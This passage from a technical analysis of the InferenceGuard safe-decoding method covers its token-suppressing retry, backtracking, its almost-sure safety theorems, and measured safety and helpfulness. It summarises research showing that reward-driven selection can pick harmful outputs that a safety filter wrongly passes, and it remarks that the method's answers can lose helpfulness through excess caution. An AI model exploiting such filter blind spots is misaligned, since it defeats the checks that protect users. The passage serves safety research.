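Selection helps only if at least one sample is worth selecting. For a harmful prompt, all 128 samples from the base model may give essentially the same advice, and another 128 may be no better. InferenceGuard therefore changes the sampling distribution for the retry.

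The decoder records which tokens appeared at each position in the failed blocks. In the second round, it subtracts a large number $n_2$ from the raw score of each recorded token at that position. Softmax turns raw score differences into probability ratios, so subtracting 10 would make a token about 22,000 times less likely relative to tokens without the penalty. Ji and colleagues intend $n_2$ to be large enough to rule the token out. The record counts how often each token appeared, but the penalty is the same for any count above zero. The decoder clears the record before the next pass.

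In the one-beam version of the example, suppose B's four failed continuations begin with "First", "You", "Start" and "You". In the second round, no block can begin with any of these words. One new block might begin with "However" and contain a warning to the user, with a safety cost of 0.5. This leaves 0.5 of the budget, so the block is kept.

This is a crude way to avoid harm, because the decoder has no information about which tokens made a block fail. It suppresses "the" and "you" along with everything else. If the failed blocks contain every natural way to begin a sentence, the retry has to begin unnaturally. The same advice can come back with one extra word at the front, since that word moves every later word to a new position. All beams share the record, so a failure after one prefix also limits what can follow another.

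Even so, much of the improvement seems to come from the retry. Ji and colleagues also ran a beam search with the violation state but without the memory of failed blocks. On Alpaca-7B, it kept 58.89 per cent of responses within budget with 128 candidates and 61.79 per cent with 256. InferenceGuard without the critic reached 88.14 per cent with 128. Its two rounds together sample no more blocks than one round of 256, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gap. If the two searches were otherwise the same, most of the gain came from suppressing tokens. The average task reward fell, though, from 8.29 for the plain search with 128 candidates to 7.08 with the retry.

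Ji and colleagues also argue that sampling blocks from the base model keeps the text coherent without an explicit penalty for straying from the model. That holds for the first round, but the retry samples from an altered distribution. One of their Alpaca-7B examples with the critic contains the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". Suppressing common words could produce phrasing like this, but the example doesn't show whether a retry took place.

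If the second round also fails, decoding continues with the blocks it has. They all score $n$, so they tie for the 32 places, and a block 0.1 over the budget has no advantage over one 40 over. Under direct queries with non-negative costs, every response that continues from these blocks exceeds the budget. Under the critic-only rule, the penalty may come from a wrong prediction, so a later block can still lead to a response within budget.

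This exit matters in practice because InferenceGuard without the critic left about 12 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses over budget. At the end of the search, any complete candidate within budget would have outscored every candidate with the penalty. So if the program followed the published rules, the last pass must have ended without an acceptable candidate for those prompts.

Either of two small changes would make the exit less harmful. The decoder could rank failed beams by $z$ and continue with the least harmful ones, or it could stop and return a stock refusal, as *Safety Game* does when its solver fails. A refusal would be less helpful on some prompts, but the operator would know what users see when the search fails.

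### Why token-by-token methods gain little from the violation state

Ji and colleagues found that $z$ has no influence on ARGS or RE-Control until it changes sign, and by then neither method can recover. The February 2025 version of their paper gives no figures for this.

When ARGS chooses among 20 candidate tokens, the violation state can change the choice only if some candidates would use up the budget and others wouldn't. That will be rare, because the cost model scores the whole prefix and one more token usually changes the score very little, so the candidates will tend to either all stay within the budget or all use it up.

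RE-Control has a related problem. It adjusts the activations by following the slope of its value network, taking 30 steps in Ji and colleagues' runs, but the reshaped cost is flat in $z$ on either side of zero, so there is no slope to follow except at the jump.

### A penalty that grows as the budget shrinks

A simple way to make the budget influence decoding earlier is to multiply the safety cost of each candidate token by a weight that grows as the remaining budget $z$ shrinks, such as $5/z$. Suppose token X has a task reward 2 points higher than token Y, and X has a safety cost of 1 while Y has none. When $z$ is 10, the weight is 0.5 and the decoder picks X. When $z$ is 2, the weight is 2.5 and the decoder picks Y, even though some budget remains. A weight that varies smoothly with $z$ would also give RE-Control a gradient to follow.

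However, this penalty depends only on the cost so far. A sentence that begins "The easiest way to get into the network is" may have used almost none of the budget, so the weight is still low when the decoder commits to those words. By the time the weight is high, nearly every grammatical continuation may be harmful, leaving the decoder to produce either harmful text or nonsense. False costs also lower $z$ and raise the weight, even on harmless text.

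Strong pressure on single tokens can sharply reduce task reward. When Ji and colleagues steered a version of ARGS with the cost model alone, its average task reward on Alpaca-7B was 0.19, compared with 6.15 for the unsteered model. One answer begins "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge" and never gets to a point. This version used a constant penalty. A growing penalty would do less damage early in the response, but it would produce the same pressure near the limit, where the decoder has the fewest good options.

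### Going back instead of carrying on

The decoder cannot recover because it never deletes anything. Text is easy to delete, so a token-by-token decoder could store the state $z$ after every token, remove the last 20 or 30 tokens when $z$ reaches zero, restore the earlier value and try again. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) combines a guard model with a rollback mechanism of this kind.

Backtracking answers the objection but places new requirements on the decoder. Greedy ARGS would make the same choices again after going back, so it would need random sampling or a record of failed tokens like InferenceGuard's. The decoder also has to go back far enough. If the harmful passage began 40 tokens ago, deleting 20 leaves the first half of it in place. Finally, the decoder can't show users text it may still delete, so it has to hold back at least as many tokens as it might remove.

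A decoder that deletes 32 tokens and tries again works much like a blockwise search that tests its candidates one at a time. Suppose one continuation in ten stays within budget. On average, the backtracking decoder needs ten attempts and generates at most 320 tokens, while InferenceGuard samples 4,096 tokens in one round. But InferenceGuard can sample its blocks in parallel and would have about 13 safe ones to choose from, whereas the backtracking decoder accepts the first safe block even if it is barely useful.

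A token-by-token method could therefore use the violation state if it had a growing penalty and could backtrack. The penalty would reduce the number of dead ends, and backtracking would get the decoder out of the rest.

InferenceGuard could also use backtracking. Its retry replaces only the current block and never returns to an earlier one. In the one-beam example, the decoder keeps B, which has 1 left in its budget, and discards D, which has all 10. If both rounds after B fail, D would be the obvious place to resume, but the decoder no longer has it. Storing the text and the value of $z$ for each discarded block would take very little memory, and the base model could recompute the cached keys and values if the decoder returned to that block.

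## What the almost-sure safety guarantee proves

Some InferenceGuard responses exceed the safety budget, although Ji and colleagues describe the method as almost surely safe. The theorems in the February 2025 version of their paper apply to an ideal policy that minimises the reshaped cost exactly. The search with 128 blocks only approximates that policy.

### The two theorems

The latent-space theorem connects the text problem to the base model's internal activations, which the critic uses as input. Let $\phi$ map a prefix $s$ to those activations: the cached keys and values $h$ and the last hidden state $o$. The latent problem replaces $s$ with $\phi(s)$ and leaves the violation state $z$ unchanged. It has the same costs as the text problem,

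$$\bar{C}^{\,n}(\phi(s), z, y) = \tilde{C}^{\,n}(s, z, y),$$

and the same transition probabilities. Here $n$ is the violation penalty and $y$ is the next token.

For any finite $n$, the lowest achievable average cost $V^n$ satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V^n(h, o, z) = \min_y \big[\, \bar{C}^{\,n}(h, o, z, y) + \gamma V^n(h', o', z') \,\big].$$

The lowest achievable cost from the current state is the cost of the best next token plus the lowest achievable cost after it. As $n$ grows, $V^n$ rises towards its value under an infinite penalty. By the theorem, a policy that is optimal in the latent problem is also optimal for text. Every policy has the same average cost in both problems because each response has the same probability and cost in both.

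The proof compares only policies that choose tokens based on the activations and $z$. With the full cache this is a minor restriction, since the cache stores separate keys and values for every token and two different prefixes are very unlikely to produce the same cache. The restriction would matter if $\phi$ kept only the last few tokens, because the best policy might need the earlier ones.

The safety theorem concerns the infinite penalty. Suppose a policy $\pi^\star$ has the lowest average reshaped cost, and that this cost is finite. Then $\pi^\star$ exceeds the budget with probability zero, and no other policy that always stays within budget has a lower average task cost. The proof is short:

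1. An over-budget response with probability $p > 0$ would make the average cost infinite, since $p \times \infty = \infty$, so $\pi^\star$ never produces one.
2. A policy that never exceeds the budget never pays the penalty, so its reshaped cost equals its task cost. Since $\pi^\star$ has the lowest reshaped cost of all policies, it has the lowest task cost among the safe ones.

(Strictly, the decoder also has to check $z$ after the last token, and the theorem has to ignore responses that use up the budget exactly.)

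Step 1 doesn't use optimality, so it also covers policies that do the task badly. A decoder could achieve a finite average with very little compute by sampling one response, checking its total cost, and returning a stock refusal if the response is over budget. If the cost model puts the refusal within budget for every prompt, this decoder is almost surely safe in the theorem's sense. It would refuse about 70 per cent of the February 2025 test prompts with Alpaca-7B, so the practical difficulty is to stay within budget and still be useful.

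### What a finite penalty gives

A real decoder uses a finite $n$. The latent-space theorem shows that the optimal cost approaches the infinite-penalty cost as $n$ grows, but it doesn't give the probability of a violation for a particular $n$. That probability has a simple bound.

Suppose that the final task cost always lies between 0 and $C$, that some policy never exceeds the budget, and that an over-budget response costs $n$ once, in place of its task cost. Let $p$ be the optimal policy's violation probability. Its average cost is at least $np$, and the safe policy's average cost is at most $C$. The optimal policy can't cost more than the safe one, so

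$$np \le C, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p \le \frac{C}{n}.$$

With $C = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the optimal policy exceeds the budget at most 1 per cent of the time.

For text, the exact optimum is better than this bound. The decoder chooses every token, so a policy's average cost is a weighted average over responses. If $n$ is larger than $C$, moving probability from an over-budget response to one within budget always lowers that average. The optimum therefore has zero probability of violation, even with $n = 11$.

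The weaker bound matters when the outcome is partly random. Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a penalty of 10, or a shortcut that has no penalty unless it fails, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time. If the penalty for failure is $n = 1{,}000$, the shortcut's average penalty is 5, so the optimal robot takes it. A decoder that chose only the first block and let the base model finish the response would face the same kind of gamble.

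No practical search is exactly optimal, so it is more useful to know what a near-optimal policy guarantees. Let $J^\star$ be the lowest task cost within budget. A policy with violation probability $p$ has an average cost of at least $(1-p)J^\star + pn$. If its average cost is within $\delta$ of the optimum, then

$$p \le \frac{\delta}{n - J^\star} \le \frac{\delta}{n - C}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ and the same $C$ and $n$, this gives about 0.1 per cent. The formula also gives a minimum cost gap for an observed violation rate. In the February 2025 version, InferenceGuard without the critic exceeded the budget on about 12 per cent of Alpaca-7B's prompts. With these values of $C$ and $n$, its average cost would be at least 117 above the optimum, assuming every prompt has a response within budget. The search was therefore far from the policy in the theorem.

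### How well the assumptions fit the implementation

**Some response stays within budget.** This assumption probably holds for almost every prompt, because every string, including a short refusal, has a positive probability under the unmodified distribution that Ji and colleagues sample from. It could fail if an operator removed unlikely tokens and every refusal began with one of them, or if the cost model gave refusals high scores. But the theorem requires only that an acceptable response exist, so it applies equally whether one response in a billion is acceptable or one in two.

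**The latent representation preserves costs and transitions exactly.** The base model computes its next activations from the current ones and the next token, so the transitions match. The costs can match too, as long as $\phi$ maps different prefixes to different representations. However, the trained critic compresses the activations and makes prediction errors, and the theorem has no term for those errors.

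The critic also learns a different quantity from $V^n$, because it predicts how the unsteered base model would finish, not how the optimal policy would. InferenceGuard without the critic avoids both problems and doesn't need the latent-space theorem, because it runs the reward and cost models on the text itself.

The proof assumes that **costs are never negative**, but the cost model does produce negative scores (see the section on measuring safety cost). Step 1 still holds, because if $z$ is positive after the last token, the total is below the budget whatever the signs of the individual costs. Step 2 fails because the reshaped cost excludes responses that go over budget and later come back under it, and one of those might have the lowest task cost.

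The latent-space theorem also assumes that task costs are non-negative, but InferenceGuard's average task cost on Alpaca-7B was −7.08 in the February 2025 version. Adding a large enough constant to every final task cost makes them non-negative. This wouldn't affect the ranking of responses without discounting, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ it changes the ranking slightly. For example, an added 20 becomes 19.8 for a 10-token response and 17.6 for a 128-token response, which favors the longer response by 2.2.

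The guarantee assumes that the decoder finds the optimum, which is the assumption that fails most clearly. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in the February 2025 version that a selection strategy guaranteed to reach a safe solution "does not consider how many samples would be necessary".

### How often sampling misses every safe block

If a block sampled from the base model keeps the response within budget with probability $q$, then none of $N$ independent samples does so with probability $(1-q)^N$.

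| Share of blocks within budget | 128 draws miss them all | 256 draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 28% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 77% |

The probability that all $N$ sampled blocks fail is above zero for every finite $N$ unless all blocks are acceptable. Sampling alone therefore can't satisfy an almost-sure constraint, and the decoder needs something to return when every sample fails. InferenceGuard's retry changes the sampling distribution, so its second round may do better or worse than another 128 ordinary draws.

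If only 1 per cent of blocks are acceptable in each pass, and all 128 draws continue text that is still within budget, the decoder finds an acceptable block in all four passes of a full-length response 27 per cent of the time. With 256 draws per pass, this rises to 73 per cent. InferenceGuard can do worse because it divides its draws among 32 beams. If only one beam is within budget, about four of the next 128 blocks continue it, and there is a 96 per cent chance that none of the four is acceptable.

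Prompts differ greatly in their share of acceptable responses, so the average share is a poor guide to how often sampling will find one. In the February 2025 version, best-of-200 with the violation penalty left 40 per cent of responses over budget, and best-of-500 left 34 per cent. If every prompt had Alpaca-7B's average share of acceptable responses in that version, 29 per cent, 200 samples would virtually always include one.

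If those searches returned a response within budget whenever they found one, then for about a third of the prompts none of the 500 samples was acceptable. If 1 per cent of a prompt's responses were acceptable, all 500 samples would be unacceptable only 0.7 per cent of the time, so the acceptable share must have been below 1 per cent for nearly all of these prompts. More sampling helps little here, and the decoder has to change the distribution it samples from or refuse.

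### Safe according to the cost model

Even a perfect search couldn't correct errors in the cost model, because the guarantee covers only the total that the model computes. If the model scored every text zero, every decoder would count as almost surely safe.

Ji and colleagues revised their abstract to make its safety claim more accurate. In February 2025, they wrote that their method "ensures" that language models generate safe responses almost surely. In the June 2025 revision, they wrote that it "aims to" do so, with respect to a given cost model. "Aims to" allows for a search that fails, and the reference to the cost model allows for scores that are wrong.

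The February 2025 version also does not settle whether the guarantee extends to jailbreak prompts. The proof does not depend on where the prompt comes from, so the theorem holds for jailbreaks as well. The uncertainty is whether the cost model's scores are accurate, since a prompt designed to disguise harm may also produce text whose harm the model underestimates.

### Safety hacking

If a cost model misses 1 per cent of harmful responses, the decoder may output harmful responses more often than that figure suggests. It picks the responses with the highest task reward among those that pass, and the harmful ones that pass may have unusually high rewards.

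*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) analyses this problem for a simple decoder. Constrained best-of-N samples $N$ complete responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward, or nothing if all are rejected. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe. The paper cites InferenceGuard among the methods that filter responses and then rank them.

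For a reward threshold $t$, let $\Psi_{\text{safe}}(t)$ be the probability that one sample is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_{\text{unsafe}}(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe sample that passes. Then for every $t$,

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{hacking}] \ge \big(1 - \Psi_{\text{safe}}\big)^N - \big(1 - \Psi_{\text{safe}} - \Psi_{\text{unsafe}}\big)^N.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted sample scores above $t$ and no safe accepted sample does. When this happens, an unsafe sample has the highest score and is selected. Swapping safe and unsafe gives a lower bound on the probability that hacking does not occur, and therefore an upper bound on the probability that it does.

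Suppose no safe response can score above $t$, and 1 per cent of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above $t$. The bound becomes $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 63 per cent for 100 samples and 99 per cent for 500. As in the sampling problem, more samples make the decoder more likely to find a response within budget, but they also make it more likely to find a harmful one that the filter wrongly passes.

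The main theorem concerns the limit as $N$ goes to infinity. Suppose there is a threshold $t_N$, which may change with $N$, such that the expected number of safe samples above it, $N\Psi_{\text{safe}}(t_N)$, goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, $N\Psi_{\text{unsafe}}(t_N)$, goes to infinity. Then the probability of safety hacking approaches one.

A low average error in the safety model doesn't prevent an unsafe response from being selected. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two responses that both pass the filter. The unsafe one has a probability of $\varepsilon$ and a slightly higher reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a filter threshold of 0.95, the safety model's root-mean-square error is only 0.03. Yet 3,000 samples include the unsafe response 95 per cent of the time, and it is then selected because its reward is higher.

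The effect also appeared in a simulation. In each draw, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and accepted, 1 per cent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates had a lower true reward, 0.2 against 0.8, but the error in their estimated rewards had a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the safe ones. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3 per cent with one sample to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When both groups had the same error of 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples, so a large $N$ alone doesn't cause the problem.

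### How large the effect is with language models

Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful test prompts. They filtered the responses with Llama-Guard-3-8B and ranked them with Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF. They then used a separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to label the selected responses as safe or unsafe. The experiment also included a second reward model, Skywork, and a second filter, ShieldGemma.

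| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, $N = 1$ | Unsafe, $N = 256$ | No safe response passed, $N = 256$ | Unsafe response outscored a safe one, $N = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The percentages cover cases in which at least one response passed the filter. The last two columns add up to the total at $N = 256$, apart from rounding.

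With Llama Guard and Beaver, the larger search made unsafe selections about 50% more common. In nearly all of these cases, a safe response was available but an unsafe one scored higher. Beaver's scores for the selected responses rose with $N$, but GPT-5-mini, which judged both safety and usefulness, rated them worse.

The effect is much smaller than in the simulation, and changing the reward model reversed it. Beaver was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, so it may well score a working answer to a harmful request above a refusal. Skywork more often gave the highest score to a safe response. This is encouraging for operators who can choose their reward model, but the result covers only 256 samples and could change with more. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat its labels as ground truth.

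### Limiting the preference for high rewards

As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. Instead of always returning the top response, it draws one of the $m$ accepted responses at random and favours higher rewards only to a limited degree. It first clips extreme rewards to a fixed range of width $R$. The probability of returning response $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{1}{m}\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{r_i - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

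where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward counts. Take three accepted responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the probabilities are 0, 17 and 83 per cent. With $\beta = 5$, they are about 24, 31 and 44 per cent. Constrained best-of-N would return the third response every time.

Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter. If at least one response passes, then

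$$\mathbb{P}[\text{hacking}] \le \kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

The bound doesn't contain $N$, so a larger search can't push the probability above it. The simulation used $\kappa = 0.025$, $R = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives a bound of 34 per cent. The measured rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every $N$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the rate rose to 15 per cent at 8,192 samples, because the method then almost always chose the sample with the highest reward.

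This remedy doesn't remove harmful responses that have already passed the filter. It can also fail to take advantage of a good reward model. With Skywork and 256 samples, cPes returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for constrained best-of-N. The remedy is mainly useful when the operator doesn't know how the reward model ranks harmful text.

### Does this apply to blockwise search?

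The theorems require complete responses sampled independently from a fixed distribution. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude beam search and other stepwise methods. They suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores could worsen safety hacking, but they don't establish this.

Their bounds apply to a single choice of block, provided one can say whether each block is truly safe. Choosing the best of $N$ blocks that fit the budget, from a fixed prefix, is constrained best-of-N with blocks in place of responses. The bounds don't cover the whole response, because the next choice starts from a prefix that the scores have already influenced. As a rough illustration, if each of four choices independently had a 9 per cent chance of selecting a misjudged harmful block, 31 per cent of responses would contain at least one.

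Blockwise search also explores more combinations than best-of-N. Choosing among 128 candidate blocks four times allows up to 268 million combinations, so the search can reach rarer, higher-reward responses. On the other hand, the cost model rescores the text as it grows and may detect harm in an earlier block once the next sentence makes it clear, whereas a best-of-N filter scores each response only once.

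It isn't clear which effect is larger for InferenceGuard. Its reward model comes from ARGS and covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may favour safe responses more than Beaver does. The safety rates in the February 2025 version don't show which effect is larger, because the same cost model is used to filter the blocks and score the results. A hacked response passes that model by definition, so it counts as safe. Detecting hacked responses would require human labels or an independent classifier.

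A blockwise decoder could use cPes to choose each block, but the protection weakens with every choice. In one choice, cPes can make a block at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it would be under random selection among accepted blocks. With $R = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is 5, and over four choices it can reach $5^4 = 625$. The bound on hacking then exceeds 100 per cent even for $\kappa = 0.025$, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the factor for the whole response at 5, the operator would have to raise $\beta$ to about 8, which would give the reward much less influence over each block.

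## Measured safety, helpfulness and running time

The theorems cover an ideal policy, so only experiments can show how often InferenceGuard's search stays within the budget. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Ji and colleagues tested it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their example prompts include a request for help with a cyberattack on a financial institution and a question about whether selling counterfeit goods is legal.

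Ji and colleagues used two base models, Alpaca-7B and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, and compared InferenceGuard with best-of-N, beam search, ARGS and RE-Control. None of the other four methods was designed with a safety limit, so they gave safety cost a fixed weight of 5 in each and called that weight a Lagrangian multiplier. They also ran best-of-N and beam search with the violation state in place of the weight. Every method used the same cost model and the same reward model, which came from ARGS.

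### What the safety rate counts

The safety rate is the share of responses whose total safety cost $C_i$ stays within the budget of 10. For $m$ responses,

$$\text{safety rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i \le 10\,].$$

A response with a total of 10.1 counts as a failure, just like one with a total of 100. The rate also depends on the budget, and the February 2025 version has results for only one budget.

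The safety rates were probably measured on 759 responses, although the test set has 3,400 entries. Of the 20 rates printed with two decimals, 19 match a whole number of responses out of 759 to within 0.01 of a percentage point, and few would match by chance. Several entries may share a prompt, which would explain the difference. If 759 is right, each Alpaca-7B rate has a margin of error of about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The perfect score on Beaver-7B-v3 also doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a method that failed on 0.4 per cent of prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 759.

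### The February 2025 results

All the searches in this table except ARGS used 128 candidates per round. Times are seconds per response.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: safety rate | Reward | Time | Beaver-7B-v3: safety rate | Reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beam search, fixed weight | 50.2% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beam search, violation state | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
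| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |
| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |

The two beam searches give the best evidence for the violation state because they have the same listed settings but score candidates differently. Replacing the fixed weight with the violation state improved both safety and reward on both base models. The same change also improved both measures for best-of-200. On Alpaca-7B, its safety rate rose from 54.2 to 60.1 per cent and its reward from 5.25 to 7.51, with no change in running time. On Beaver-7B-v3, its safety rate rose from 85.8 to 97.8 per cent and its reward from 6.61 to 9.01.

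The fixed weight may not have been a strong baseline, though. Ji and colleagues used a weight of 5 in almost every experiment and tried 10 only for best-of-500 on Alpaca-7B, where it raised the safety rate from 52.2 to 54.0 per cent and lowered the reward from 6.04 to 5.51. Unlike Chittepu and colleagues, they did not calibrate the weight to a safety limit. With a weight of 5, best-of-200 on Alpaca-7B had a lower reward than the unsteered model, and nearly half its responses still exceeded the safety budget.

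The penalised searches may also have been optimising the wrong quantity. Their formula adds five times the safety cost to the task cost, but Ji and colleagues don't specify whether the safety cost is the text's latest score or the running total. If it is the latest score, the searches weren't directly penalising the running total, which determines the safety rate. The violation state works directly on that total, so some of its advantage could come from the choice of measure.

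Replacing the weight reduced the share of over-budget responses much more, proportionally, on the safety-trained model. The share fell from 12.6 to 2.6 per cent on Beaver-7B-v3, and from 49.8 to 41.1 per cent on Alpaca-7B. This makes sense because the violation state can only reject bad blocks, and a safety-trained model generates more good ones to choose from.

### How much credit the retry deserves

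On Alpaca-7B, the largest gain is 29 points, from beam search with the violation state to InferenceGuard without the critic. The listed settings for the two methods differ only in that InferenceGuard allows a second round of sampling when every block fails. Ji and colleagues offer the same explanation, describing plain beam search as "blind to its previous mistakes".

The running times fit this account. The plain search took 39 seconds, and a retry in every pass would double that to 78. InferenceGuard took 65 seconds, as expected if about two in three passes needed a retry. On Beaver-7B-v3, both methods took 39 seconds, so retries must have been rare, and the safety rate rose by only 2.3 points.

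Suppressing failed tokens probably matters more in a retry than the extra samples, judging by the plain search with 256 candidates. A proper test would run the retry with and without suppression, but the February 2025 version doesn't include one. It also doesn't give the scoring formula for the plain search with the violation state, so the rows could differ in a second way.

The critic's contribution is harder to distinguish from noise. On Alpaca-7B, the rise from 88.1 to 91.0 per cent amounts to 22 more responses out of 759. If the two runs were independent samples, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3 points, slightly more than the difference. Both versions were tested on the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise, but calculating how much more precise would require the result for each prompt. On Beaver-7B-v3, the gain from the critic is two responses.

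### A lower average cost with more violations

The method with the lower average safety cost often had the worse safety rate. On Alpaca-7B, beam search with the fixed weight had an average cost of −1.02, and half its responses exceeded the budget. Beam search with the violation state had a higher average cost of 0.64, but 41 per cent of its responses exceeded the budget.

A method can have a higher average cost than another but exceed the budget less often. Suppose the budget is 10, and one method produces five responses with a cost of 0 and five with a cost of 11. Its average cost is 5.5, and half of its responses exceed the budget. Another method produces six responses with a cost of 9 and four with a cost of 11. Its average is 9.8, but only 40 per cent of its responses exceed the budget.

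The two scoring rules encourage exactly this difference. A fixed weight gives credit for reducing a cost from 5 to 0, although the response was already within budget. The violation state gives no credit for that, so the search can spend its choices on reward. On Beaver-7B-v3, the fixed weight lowered the average cost from −2.89 to −4.21 but left 12.6 per cent of responses over budget. With the violation state, the average barely moved, to −2.94, while the share over budget fell from 24 per cent to under 3. (Part of the gap may also arise because the published averages probably use final scores, not running totals.)

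In discussing a plot of rewards and costs, Ji and colleagues write that InferenceGuard's maximum cumulative cost stays just under the budget. That can't be true of every response on Alpaca-7B, because about 9 per cent exceeded the budget even with the critic.

### Safe answers that don't help

ARGS steered by the cost model alone kept 81.6 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses within budget, better than any beam search without the retry. On Beaver-7B-v3, it reached 98.4 per cent. Its average reward was close to zero on both models. Much of its output is ungrammatical and never answers the question, but stays within budget because nonsense is rarely harmful. Asked about counterfeit goods, it produced "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise worldwide" and then strayed from the topic.

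The version of ARGS with both a reward and a safety penalty did better, with a safety rate of 75.8 per cent and a reward of 3.21 on Alpaca-7B, but it too produces incoherent sentences. The weights may be the cause. In the formula as Ji and colleagues print it, the base model's probability for a token has a weight of 2.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the base model can add at most 2.5 points to a token's score. A safety cost of 0.5, with a weight of 5, is enough to cancel even the largest advantage the base model can give a grammatical word.

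RE-Control had little effect. Its safety rate on Alpaca-7B was 29.5 per cent, or 29.7 with the penalty, against 29.47 for the base model. In three of the four printed examples, its answer is identical to the base model's. Ji and colleagues note that it underperforms "in our setting", and an effect this small may reflect that setting more than the method.

InferenceGuard's rewards were higher than those of both unsteered models, so by this measure it did not achieve safety by producing nonsense. But the reward model that measured helpfulness had also selected the blocks, which inflates the scores. This model scores harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a polite refusal may get a good reward without helping the user.

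In the printed Beaver-7B-v3 examples, the unsteered model produces an answer that selling counterfeit goods raises no legal issue. InferenceGuard with the critic produces a safer and more accurate answer, which states that it does and lists the areas of law and the possible penalties.

The other example is a question about how to use drugs without becoming addicted. The unsteered model recommends using as little as possible, in a safe and controlled environment, and seeking a licensed counsellor. InferenceGuard with the critic advises against using drugs at all, because there are other ways to manage stress or enjoy life. Someone who is going to use drugs anyway gets less practical advice from the second answer, and neither the safety rate nor the reward reliably measures that loss. The February 2025 version does not include a test for over-refusal, which would require harmless requests and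 a judge who checks whether each one got a proper answer.

### What the search costs

On Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard took about 60 times as long as the base model. ARGS was even slower, at 78 to 111 seconds, because it scores candidates at every token. Ji and colleagues ran the experiments on Nvidia V100 graphics processors. Newer hardware would shorten all the times, but InferenceGuard's search would still need far more computation than ordinary sampling.

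A full-length response has four blocks of 32 tokens, so 65 seconds is about 16 seconds per block. Readers would wait that long for the first block even if a service released each one as soon as the search chose it. At the same speed, a 1,280-token answer would take nearly 11 minutes.

The timings are only a rough guide. Beam search with the fixed weight took 32 seconds on Alpaca-7B but 64 on Beaver-7B-v3, although the models are the same size and both rows list 128 candidates. The Beaver rows may list half the true number of candidates, because their times for 64 and 128 candidates (36 and 64 seconds) are close to the Alpaca times for 128 and 256 (32 and 60 seconds). If so, the fixed weight had twice as many candidates as the violation state on Beaver and still did worse.

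The critic adds little time per response, 6 seconds on Alpaca-7B and no noticeable time on Beaver-7B-v3, but it has to be trained first. Ji and colleagues sampled five responses from the base model for each training prompt, up to 187,000 in total, and trained the critic for 50 passes over the data. The critic takes the base model's internal activations as input, so changing the base model generally means training a new critic. InferenceGuard without the critic doesn't need this training and, on these results, is only slightly less safe.

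Safety training looks like the better place to start for an operator who can choose the base model. Beaver-7B-v3, using the violation state and a search listed at only 64 candidates, reached a safety rate of 95.4 per cent and a reward of 9.84 in 22 seconds. It did better on all three measures than Alpaca-7B with the full method and the critic. The comparison somewhat favours Beaver, because the same research project produced both its safety training and the cost model that graded it. Safety training also requires computation, but only once, while search adds computation to every response.

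### The June 2025 figures

The June 2025 revision adds two base models: Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and Vicuna-7B, an earlier chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA.

| Base model | February 2025, with critic | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 91.04% | 94.46% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 98.45% |
| Vicuna-7B | – | 98.97% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 100% | 100% |

On Alpaca-7B, the share of responses over budget fell from 9.0 to 5.5 per cent between the two versions. Alpaca-7B remained the hardest of the four models, which is expected if the search relies on the base model to produce acceptable blocks. The rates for the two added models are encouraging because those models are outside the Alpaca and Beaver pair. But a rate near 99 per cent doesn't by itself show how much the search contributed, since a model may often meet the budget without steering, as Beaver-7B-v3 did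 three times in four.

All four models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. A stronger base model would probably produce more acceptable blocks, which should help the search, but it could also write harmful text that is more capable and harder for a small cost model to recognise.

### How far to trust the safety rate

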